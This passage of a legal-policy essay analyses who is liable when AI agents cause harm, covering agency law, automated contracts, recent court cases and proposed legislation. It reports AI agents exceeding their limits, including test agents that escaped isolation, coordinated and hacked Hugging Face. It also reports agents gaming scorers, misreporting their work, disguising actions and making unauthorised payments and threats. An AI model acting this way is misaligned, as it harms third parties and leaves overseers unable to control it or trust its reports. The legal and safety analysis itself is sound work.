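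| Joint planning: the agent advises and a person acts on the advice | Professional negligence and negligent misrepresentation | The professional, if the system was open about its uncertainty; the developer, if it was not |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | An employee's "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

Under the rule behind the contractor model, a homeowner who hires a roofer generally does not pay for damage the roofer carelessly causes, because the roofer decides how to do the work. An employer does pay for damage its staff carelessly cause, because it can direct how they work. The homeowner may still be liable for choosing an obviously incompetent roofer or for ordering work that is dangerous by nature.

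Responsibility differs when an agent only gives advice, because a person decides whether to act on it. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A professional has to check advice before relying on it. Yao would blame the software's developer in part if the software had presented invented cases as ones it had retrieved, with no warning and no sources.

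The word "frolic" comes from *Joel v. Morison*, an 1834 English case about a cart that knocked down a pedestrian. An employer is liable for a driver who takes a small detour while on the job, but not for one on a frolic of his own. Yao applies this rule to agents that abandon their users' goals. In Yao's view, the user is then not liable, and the developer is liable for selling a system that could abandon those goals without checking with the user.

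To decide which type fits, Yao would have the court read the agent's log to answer four questions. Did a human set an overall goal? Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects other people, without asking for confirmation? The case is joint planning if the agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised end, and drift if it substituted an end of its own.

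Under these rules, the Davos sponsorship counts as joint planning, because paying for a sponsorship is a recognisable way of getting into a conference. Yao concludes that a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure commitment. If the product had no spending cap and no confirmation step, its developer, the tool's supplier or the business deploying it may be liable. Heyneman would share the fault if he knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

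The maintainer's case changes type as it develops. It begins as joint planning, when the operator gives the agent a lawful set of tasks, and moves towards drift when the agent turns a rejection into a personal attack. Publishing the attack then raises the question of why the agent could post without review. Yao says the operator's liability depends on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warning signs. Yao adds that the developer or deployer may bear the main liability if the system lacked review gates.

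### An instruction with two meanings

In an earlier example, a user told his agent to get a supplier's price down "whatever it takes", and the agent threatened to post false reviews. This is joint planning, because the log contains a human goal and the threat is plainly a means to it. Under the contractor rule, the user is liable only if he controlled or knowingly approved the threat. He would argue that he meant hard bargaining, and the supplier would argue that he had approved every method in advance.

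Yao acknowledges the problem, saying that the ordinary language of authorisation "can then point both ways". Yao proposes asking whether the harmful step belonged to a plan the user shared, or whether the agent picked it and never presented it for approval. This test favours the user here, since he never saw the threat. But it would favour him just as much if he had deliberately worded his instructions so that he would never have to see it. People in the die-roll experiment described above did something similar when they turned a dial towards profit and left the lying to the machine.

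The line between joint planning and drift can also depend on how the facts are described. The attack on the maintainer looks like drift if the goal was to write useful code, but like joint planning if the agent was trying to get its code accepted by pressuring the person who had rejected it. The log may not settle this, because an agent's stated reason for a step may not be the true one. The log may also be incomplete, and Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging, which may well be the user if the agent runs on a personal computer.

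The scheme is most useful for getting courts to examine one step at a time. It is less useful for deciding what a vague instruction permitted, and courts have not yet tested it.

### Is an AI agent like a human helper?

Yao draws on older law that assumes the helper is a person. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, recognises two main kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, from what its principal has told it, that the principal wants it to take the action. It has *apparent authority* if something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A company that gives a man the title of purchasing manager may have to honour his orders even if it privately told him not to place any.

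Heyneman probably did not give the agent actual authority for the sponsorship. Whether it had apparent authority is less clear. He let the agent correspond on his behalf with people who could not know what he had told it, and a businessman might reasonably assume that someone who negotiates terms has permission to accept them. But $31,000 is a large sum for an assistant to promise overnight, and a cautious counterparty might have asked for a signature.

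Strictly speaking, though, a program has no authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law from 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. On that view, Heyneman's agent was a tool like his telephone, not a contractor. The message accepting the sponsorship would count as his own, and to get out of the deal he would have to rely on the rules about mistakes in contracts.

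Yao's comparison with contractors has a serious problem, because nobody can sue an AI agent. A homeowner can refuse to pay for a roofer's carelessness partly because the injured neighbour can sue the roofer, who may have insurance. Similarly, when an employer is excused because a driver went off on a frolic, the driver remains liable for his own driving. Yao would hold the developer liable in the agent's place. There may be good reasons for that, but neither rule provides them. A developer's liability as the seller of a defective product is a separate question.

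The contractor rule also concerns injuries to other people. It does not determine who must perform a contract, because an independent contractor with authority, such as an estate agent, can still bind a client to one. The Davos case is mostly about a contract, so the rules on automated contracting fit it better.

### Contracts that an agent makes

Legislators dealt with automated contracts before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or read the terms. The Act attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, and its official commentary extends this to the acts of the person's electronic agent.

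The Act's relief for errors mainly covers people dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. Under section 10, a person who makes a mistake in such a deal can cancel the result if the agent gave no chance to correct it, provided that the person reports the error promptly and has not benefited from the deal. This protects a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a website, but a customer whose own agent orders 100 would have to turn to the general law of mistake, which the Act leaves in place.

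UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, addressed this problem in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

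Both conditions matter. The shop described earlier needed 4,000 boxes, but its agent ordered 400,000. If the shop had bought about 4,000 every Christmas for ten years, the box-maker ought to have suspected an error and telephoned. If the shop were a new customer, the box-maker would have had no reason to doubt the order, and the shop would be bound however astonished it was. The Swiss businessman's position would depend on what the agent had told him about Heyneman and his budget. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. It seems a sensible compromise, because it leaves the risk with the person who chose to use the agent but does not protect anyone who takes advantage of an obvious mistake.

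### When a business puts software in front of the public

Businesses have had little success blaming their own software. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

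In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to think one part of a website more reliable than another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. A business whose agent also acts on its mistakes would seem, if anything, to have a weaker defence.

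A regional court in Kiel, Germany, took a similar view the same year in a case about a website that publishes company information. The site's software had matched an official notice to the wrong firm, so the site announced that a healthy company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The operator pointed out that no human had been involved. The court treated the false statement as the operator's own and held it responsible, because the operator had chosen to publish through an automated process.

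*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the supplier of software, rather than its user, must answer for decisions made with it. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

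Mobley's argument depends on the legal meaning of "agent", a person or company that acts for another. American employment discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents. Mobley argues that Workday became an agent when employers handed it part of their hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She allowed his claims of *disparate impact*, which concern practices that appear neutral but exclude a protected group more often. In her reading, Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

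One objection to treating Workday as an employer's agent is that an agent must be subject to its principal's control, and employers cannot see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, even one the employer never uses. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. This is hard to reconcile with Yao's approach, in which a user who leaves the means to an agent escapes most of the liability. A user can usually limit an agent's permissions or stop it. If the same powers give employers enough control to make Workday their agent, it is hard to see why the user should count as having none. Chang and Yao address different legal questions, but both have to decide whether unused control counts.

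The case is ongoing. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a collective claim for age discrimination. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue for disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have ruled the same way. Judge Lin disagreed, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. In June she had also allowed claims under California law on behalf of applicants nationwide. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that she did so because the company had allegedly taken part in the misconduct from its California headquarters.

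On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that it made none of the challenged decisions, that each customer chooses and configures its own features, and that no evidence shows the software scored most of those who joined. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

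If the comparison between employers holds up, it would damage the applicants' case, because it suggests the disputed features made little difference. But Workday's other main argument, that recruiters make the decisions, would shift responsibility to the employers. Employers could not then shift it to the software, and they would still be responsible for their own hiring even if Workday counted as their agent.

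### What California's AB 316 forbids

A Californian law, AB 316, took effect at the start of 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to everyone from the company that trained the model to the person who typed the instruction.

The law does not make all of these people liable. A plaintiff still has to prove the ordinary elements of a claim, such as carelessness and damage. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, show that another party was at fault, or use any other defence the law allows. The operator of the coding agent could argue that the post did the maintainer no real damage, that nothing in the agent's behaviour had suggested it would attack anyone, or that its developer should have built in a review step. Arguing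 only that the agent wrote the post by itself would not be a sufficient defence.

A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but the defence of foreseeability allows the argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and the same evidence may support both. Much therefore depends on how specific a prediction the law requires. No one could have foreseen a specific sponsorship of 24,000 francs, but anyone could foresee that an agent with power to negotiate might agree to a bad deal. Yao accepts that this general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, though not how to divide the fault.

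Yao's treatment of drift may also conflict with AB 316. A user who says he is not liable because his agent went on a frolic is making an argument very close to the one the law forbids. He would do better to argue, as AB 316 permits, that he took sensible precautions and the developer did not.

### Should a user's duty shrink as autonomy grows?

The best argument against holding users liable is that they cannot supervise actions they cannot foresee. An agent may take hundreds of steps in an hour, many in technical forms its user could not read. Shapira and colleagues also found that an agent may misreport its work, as when Ash falsely said it had deleted the secret. Under the contractor rule, users are therefore less liable when they have less control over how the agent does the work, and responsibility moves to the people who decided what the agent could do.

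This is fair to someone who buys a consumer product, keeps its default settings and gives it an ordinary request. It is less fair as a general rule, because users often choose how much autonomy to allow. The operator of the coding agent had little control over the post because he had decided not to read posts. If giving up control reduced liability, a user who reviewed every draft would be worse off in court than one who reviewed none.

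A user's duty should change, rather than shrink, as an agent becomes more autonomous. A user who approves each step should pay attention to each step. One who lets an agent run overnight can't do that, and should instead decide carefully beforehand which accounts it can reach, how much it can spend, what it can publish, and when it must stop and ask. The user can take these precautions without predicting any particular mistake.

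Users also cannot count on an agent to recognise when a task exceeds its competence. Shapira and colleagues place their agents on an autonomy scale from zero to five. The agents took actions suited to level four, such as installing software and changing their own settings, but had an understanding suited to level two. An agent at level three would recognise when a task was beyond it and hand the task back to a person. Theirs generally did not, so limits on their actions had to come from outside the agents.

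Yao's account of "autonomous mode" supports a similar conclusion. If a product offers a meaningful way to review actions and the user knowingly turns it off, the user's share of the fault may rise. But this waiver of review must be informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Permission to send replies automatically does not cover inventing defamatory claims about a stranger, and a product that treats it as if it did is still defective. Yao admits that users may come to approve confirmation requests without thinking, so a maker cannot meet its duty just by asking the user to confirm every action.

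The duty should also grow with experience. At common law, the owner of a dog that has never hurt anyone may escape liability for its first bite, but an owner who knows the dog is dangerous is liable for the next one even if he was careful. What a user knows about an agent should matter too, even if liability is not strict. A user whose agent has once promised money without permission knows it may do so again, and should not let it negotiate without a limit on what it can promise.

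A business should usually face a higher standard than a private user. It can test an agent before connecting it to customers, compare thousands of past runs and pay somebody to watch for trouble. Some laws also now impose specific duties on deployers. A private user's responsibility depends largely on what the product allows. If Heyneman's agent let him limit what it could promise and he ignored the setting, he was careless. If it had no such setting and the advertising encouraged him to hand over his correspondence and go to sleep, it is hard to say what he should have done differently, other than not use the agent.

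## What can designers do wrong, and how are they held to account?

A user can limit what an agent spends only if its designer built in a way to do so. Designers also decide which tools an agent can use, when it must stop for approval, what its training rewards and how it is tested. Carelessness in any of these decisions can hurt people before the agent has any customers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, and a model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the attack.

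### The main kinds of design fault

Computer security has an old rule, *least privilege*, that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Designers of agents are tempted to break it because an agent with narrow permissions keeps failing at jobs that one with broader permissions would finish. But an agent that meets an obstacle may use whatever access it has, including access unrelated to the job. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an agent with remote access to a person's computer that made unintended system changes and left the machine unusable, which it could not have done if it had only been able to read files.

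Agents need an *approval point*, a pause for a person's consent, before any step that is hard to undo or affects a stranger, such as a payment, a deletion or a public post. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. A pause before it removed the other person would have let him refuse. It would not have excused the hacking, because he had no power to authorise that. Designers should rule out such steps altogether. Approval also fails if the wrong person can give it, as when the laboratory agent Ash wiped its email setup because a stranger agreed.

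Designers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program scores only the result, an agent that cheats scores as well as one that does the work, and training makes cheating more common. Engineers call this *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software package. The agent found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high reward.

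Tests with live connections can affect people who never agreed to take part. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Designers have a reason to use real websites, because a model may behave differently in an environment that looks artificial. But they can often let an agent read a real site while blocking it from submitting anything.

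A designer can also build an agent that serves its vendor at the user's expense. Suppose the purchasing agent described earlier ranks suppliers by the commission they pay its maker. The shop would see a short list of offers and could not tell which ones the agent had left out. Tests for errors would not reveal the problem, because the agent would be working as designed. A draft bill from the American senator Mark Warner would address this conflict of interest by requiring agents to act transparently in the user's best interest, according to a summary from his office (2026). According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, a provider could not deal for its own benefit against a user's financial accounts, would have to act as a prudent person would, and could not remove these duties by contract.

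### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent must exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a string of data called a flag. OpenAI says it runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they will need. Most of the activity came from a research model for internal use only, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

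OpenAI intended most of these agents to work alone, without internet access. But they shared a server that supplied them with software packages and could reach the internet. The agents used it to exchange messages and to get onto the internet themselves.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

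Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved, because ExploitGym included some weaknesses that no one could exploit. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they expected the scoring program to check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

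OpenAI's figures support METR's explanation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The test gave agents a goal they could not reach, and OpenAI found that they rarely gave up.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but joined it anyway. One stopped because of this doubt, then resumed when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part. Their refusals are relevant to the designer's responsibility because they suggest that better training could have made more agents stop.

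The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### The warnings and OpenAI's response

Much of the case against OpenAI depends on what its staff knew beforehand. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, except the 27 June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites from the company's longer technical report.

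| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the shared server |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an internal team sees such activity in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opens an incident and closes the known gaps; testing later resumes |
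| 8 July | Agents restore their message board and regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses its role |

OpenAI said that the incident "should never have occurred". It acknowledged that training had reinforced a growing tendency to cheat in elaborate ways, and that the evaluation ran without protections that customers' versions have. In a later test, the usual instructions and controls reduced by more than a hundredfold the models' tendency to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also did not run its software for monitoring an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble on this evaluation. The team that saw the activity in May did not convey its significance to the people who handled the incident in July.

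The company paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. It extended its monitoring to cover such tests, and told staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress introduced a bill to require an emergency shutdown capability (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of a group of states. Alabama, one of those states, then opened its own investigation (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

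METR's inquiry gave outsiders a rare view inside OpenAI, but the company decided which dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report marks any important removals. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. In Bovens's terms, METR was only partly a forum, because it could question OpenAI and publish a judgement but could not compel an answer or impose a penalty.

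Agents disguised some of their actions as different ones in roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. A court that used an agent's log to decide who was at fault, as Yao proposes, would first have to check that the agent had not changed it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, endangering the public. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

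California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for *public nuisance*. Its Civil Code defines a public nuisance as a harmful condition or activity that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These claims suit a regulator better than a victim, because the state can use a nuisance claim against a continuing danger before it causes a disaster, but penalties would not compensate Hugging Face.

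OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

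The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out from Hugging Face days later. In August, OpenAI said that its own monitoring had raised the alarm on 19 July and that it had then notified Hugging Face. The difference matters because a company that can detect its own agents' attacks is less dangerous than one that depends on the victims to report them. Either way, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by itself, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported.

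Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that at a press conference Bonta rejected any attempt to "pass off the blame to machines". California's AB 316 already rules out that defence. OpenAI's public reply does not rely on it, and in its August account the company accepts that its own training and safeguards contributed.

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had filed a much broader suit in the same court, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the groups call unlawful include developing superintelligence and building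 AI systems that improve themselves. No defendant had responded by 13 November.

The nonprofits' case is harder to win than California's. California can point to particular precautions that OpenAI omitted in one test, and a judge can order a company to adopt them. The nonprofits need a judge to find that the development itself is unlawful, even at a company that takes every known precaution, and then to supervise a halt across an industry. Judges usually leave such large decisions to legislatures.

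### How negligence applies to a designer

Hugging Face could also sue for negligence. It would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law compensates. It would not have to prove that it had a contract with OpenAI or that OpenAI had sold anything. Negligence is therefore especially relevant to harm during testing, because strict product liability generally applies to products that a company has put on the market.

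People who create a risk of injury or property damage normally owe a duty to those they might hurt, but this duty does not usually cover purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not sue in negligence for income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its own servers, which is closer to property damage. A business that lost sales because it could not reach Hugging Face would probably not be compensated.

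American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether a defendant was negligent. Omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an unmonitored hacking test has a one in fifty chance of causing a $20 million loss. Omitting a monitor that would remove the risk would be negligent if the monitor cost less than $400,000. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, so extending the monitors to this test probably would not have been a great burden.

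OpenAI could reply that a test of dangerous abilities has to remove some safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. That is a good reason to switch off refusals, but not monitoring, which doesn't affect the model's abilities and alerts staff when the model has used them outside the test.

Showing that other laboratories were equally lax would not be enough either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm that a radio would have warned of, even though few tugs carried radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Pusateri's remark that every major laboratory has found the same problem might even help a plaintiff, because it suggests that the danger was well known.

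Fault is likely to be harder to prove against a designer that publishes less than OpenAI, which has described its own failures at length. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers, so plaintiffs will have to show carelessness while standards of reasonable care are still emerging. Another law professor, Anat Lior, notes that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light. An agent that hacks a stranger's computer during a test might justify the same inference, though Hugging Face hardly needs it given what OpenAI has published.

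Causation is less certain than those admissions suggest. OpenAI says the monitors it was using in August, after the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the version available in July may have been worse. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the evaluation continue. OpenAI can hardly escape liability by arguing that its staff would have ignored another warning, though, because Hugging Face's lawyers could answer that the decision in June was careless as well.

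### Whether a general kind of failure is foreseeable enough

A negligent defendant is normally liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. The law rarely requires the details to be foreseeable, so OpenAI would not necessarily escape liability just because nobody there could have predicted that 700 agents would attack a particular company over a scoring rule that did not exist. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. An eight-year-old boy knocked one into the hole and was severely burned in an explosion. The House of Lords allowed his claim because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child, even though no one could have expected the explosion.

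American courts often ask whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. This test works well in the Hugging Face case. Running hacking agents without adequate monitoring is careless mainly because they may escape and hack somebody, and that is what happened. The message board and the imaginary scoring rule are details of how it happened.

It should therefore be enough that a designer could foresee the general kind of failure, but that kind must be specific enough to call for a precaution. If the foreseeable risk is only that "AI may do harm", every accident is foreseeable and the requirement excludes nothing. The risk that a hacking agent will leave its test environment calls for isolation, monitoring and a person with authority to stop the test, and a designer can provide all of these without guessing which weakness the agent will find. The fake police tip is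 harder to judge, because a designer who lets agents submit forms on live websites should expect false submissions but might not expect one to reach the police.

Earlier warnings also make it easier to prove that a harm was foreseeable. OpenAI says the leaders who responded in July did not grasp what one of its teams had seen in late May. That would probably be a weak defence in court, because the law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by keeping its safety staff away from its managers.

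### Why American hacking law fits badly

If a human had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Its central offences are intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and intentionally damaging one. The CFAA also punishes some reckless damage, but only when it follows intentional unauthorised access.

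Agents like OpenAI's can commit an act that no person intended. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack, but only inside the test. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but the law does not recognise AI agents as having intentions. The old principle of innocent agency does not solve this, because it requires a person who wanted the crime. A prosecutor might argue that whoever restarted the tests in July knew that agents had escaped before, but that would show recklessness, and the CFAA requires intent.

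A victim can also bring a civil claim under the CFAA, but must show a violation of the same provisions. The statute expressly excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, which would be the most natural complaint against a careless designer.

Stanciuc reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody liable under existing law. The warning is persuasive about criminal law, but it goes too far if it also covers civil law, where liability for negligence, nuisance and consumer protection violations doesn't depend on an intention to hack.

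### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed amending the CFAA to cover agents. Hawley announced the bill on 29 September 2026, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced it. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

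The bill has separate tests for developers and for operators, who put an agent to work. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking, according to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would be liable in both ways if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute either. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

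Accounts of the bill differ on how careless a developer would have to be. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's plan makes companies liable for "reckless design". That is a higher standard than the one 葉 describes, since "reasonable precautions" and "should have known" are terms used for negligence. A developer can be negligent without ever having thought about the danger, so the difference could decide whether a well-meaning but disorganised company has committed a crime.

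OpenAI both developed and operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. As the developer, it knew that they could hack, because it was measuring how well they did so, and so the dispute would be about its precautions. Its liability as the operator would be harder to establish. Prosecutors would have to show what the people running the test knew in early July, after one team had seen warning signs and another had closed the known gaps.

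Several Republicans at a Senate hearing on 30 September stressed the need to compete with China, and Senator Joni Ernst said the country must continue to innovate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified, partly agreed, as he considers state tort law adaptable enough for many civil cases. But he warned that the need to prove intent could limit the reach of hacking law, a weakness the Hawley–Murphy bill addresses.

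A more troubling objection is that the test for developers would make criminal guilt depend almost entirely on whether a jury thinks their precautions were reasonable. Most capable general-purpose models can now do some hacking, so nearly every developer should know that its agent can. Experts have not yet settled what reasonable precautions are. That uncertainty is tolerable when the penalty is compensation, but much less so when it is prison. The fairest approach would be to require recklessness for a criminal conviction and negligence for a civil claim.

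Developers who release their models openly would face a particular difficulty, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. A court might decide that a safeguard is not a reasonable precaution if users can remove it in an afternoon. More than seventy companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, which they say strengthen defence and transparency.

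Other critics think the bill requires too little of developers. Ohm urged Congress to make them strictly liable, and a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill also deals only with hacking. It would probably cover the agent that got into the Australian fitness class, but not one that sent a false tip through a public form, or one that steered a shop towards whichever supplier paid its maker the most.

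## What does a manufacturer answer for when it sells an agent?

Under a European product liability law for products launched from 9 December 2026, a company that sells an agent will have to pay if the agent is defective and injures someone or destroys their property. This applies even if the company bought the model and the interface from other firms and its own engineers made no mistake. American law is less settled, because judges there have not agreed that software is a product.

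### How sellers go wrong

Sellers are tempted to exaggerate an agent's autonomy or safety because customers will pay for an agent they don't have to supervise. The advertisements for the purchasing agent described earlier exaggerated in this way, and the shop switched off the approvals. Car makers have faced the same temptation, and in 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system.

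A seller can also keep quiet about a danger. Suppose it knows that a stranger can take control of its browser agent by hiding text on a web page. A customer about to connect that agent to her bank account needs to know this. A notice that the agent "can make mistakes" hardly helps her, because she can't tell from it that a stranger might cause them.

Software makers can repair a product after selling it, so leaving a known fault in place is a separate wrong. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report any security weakness that attackers are exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the weakness, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*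 (2026). A maker that has filed such a report would struggle to claim in court that it did not know about the weakness.

Finally, a seller can use its contract to leave the losses with the buyer. Software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A shop that pays €40 a month for its purchasing agent would recover at most €480, even if the agent ordered 400,000 boxes by mistake. The cap would not normally bind the box-maker, who never agreed to it.

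### Europe's new product liability law

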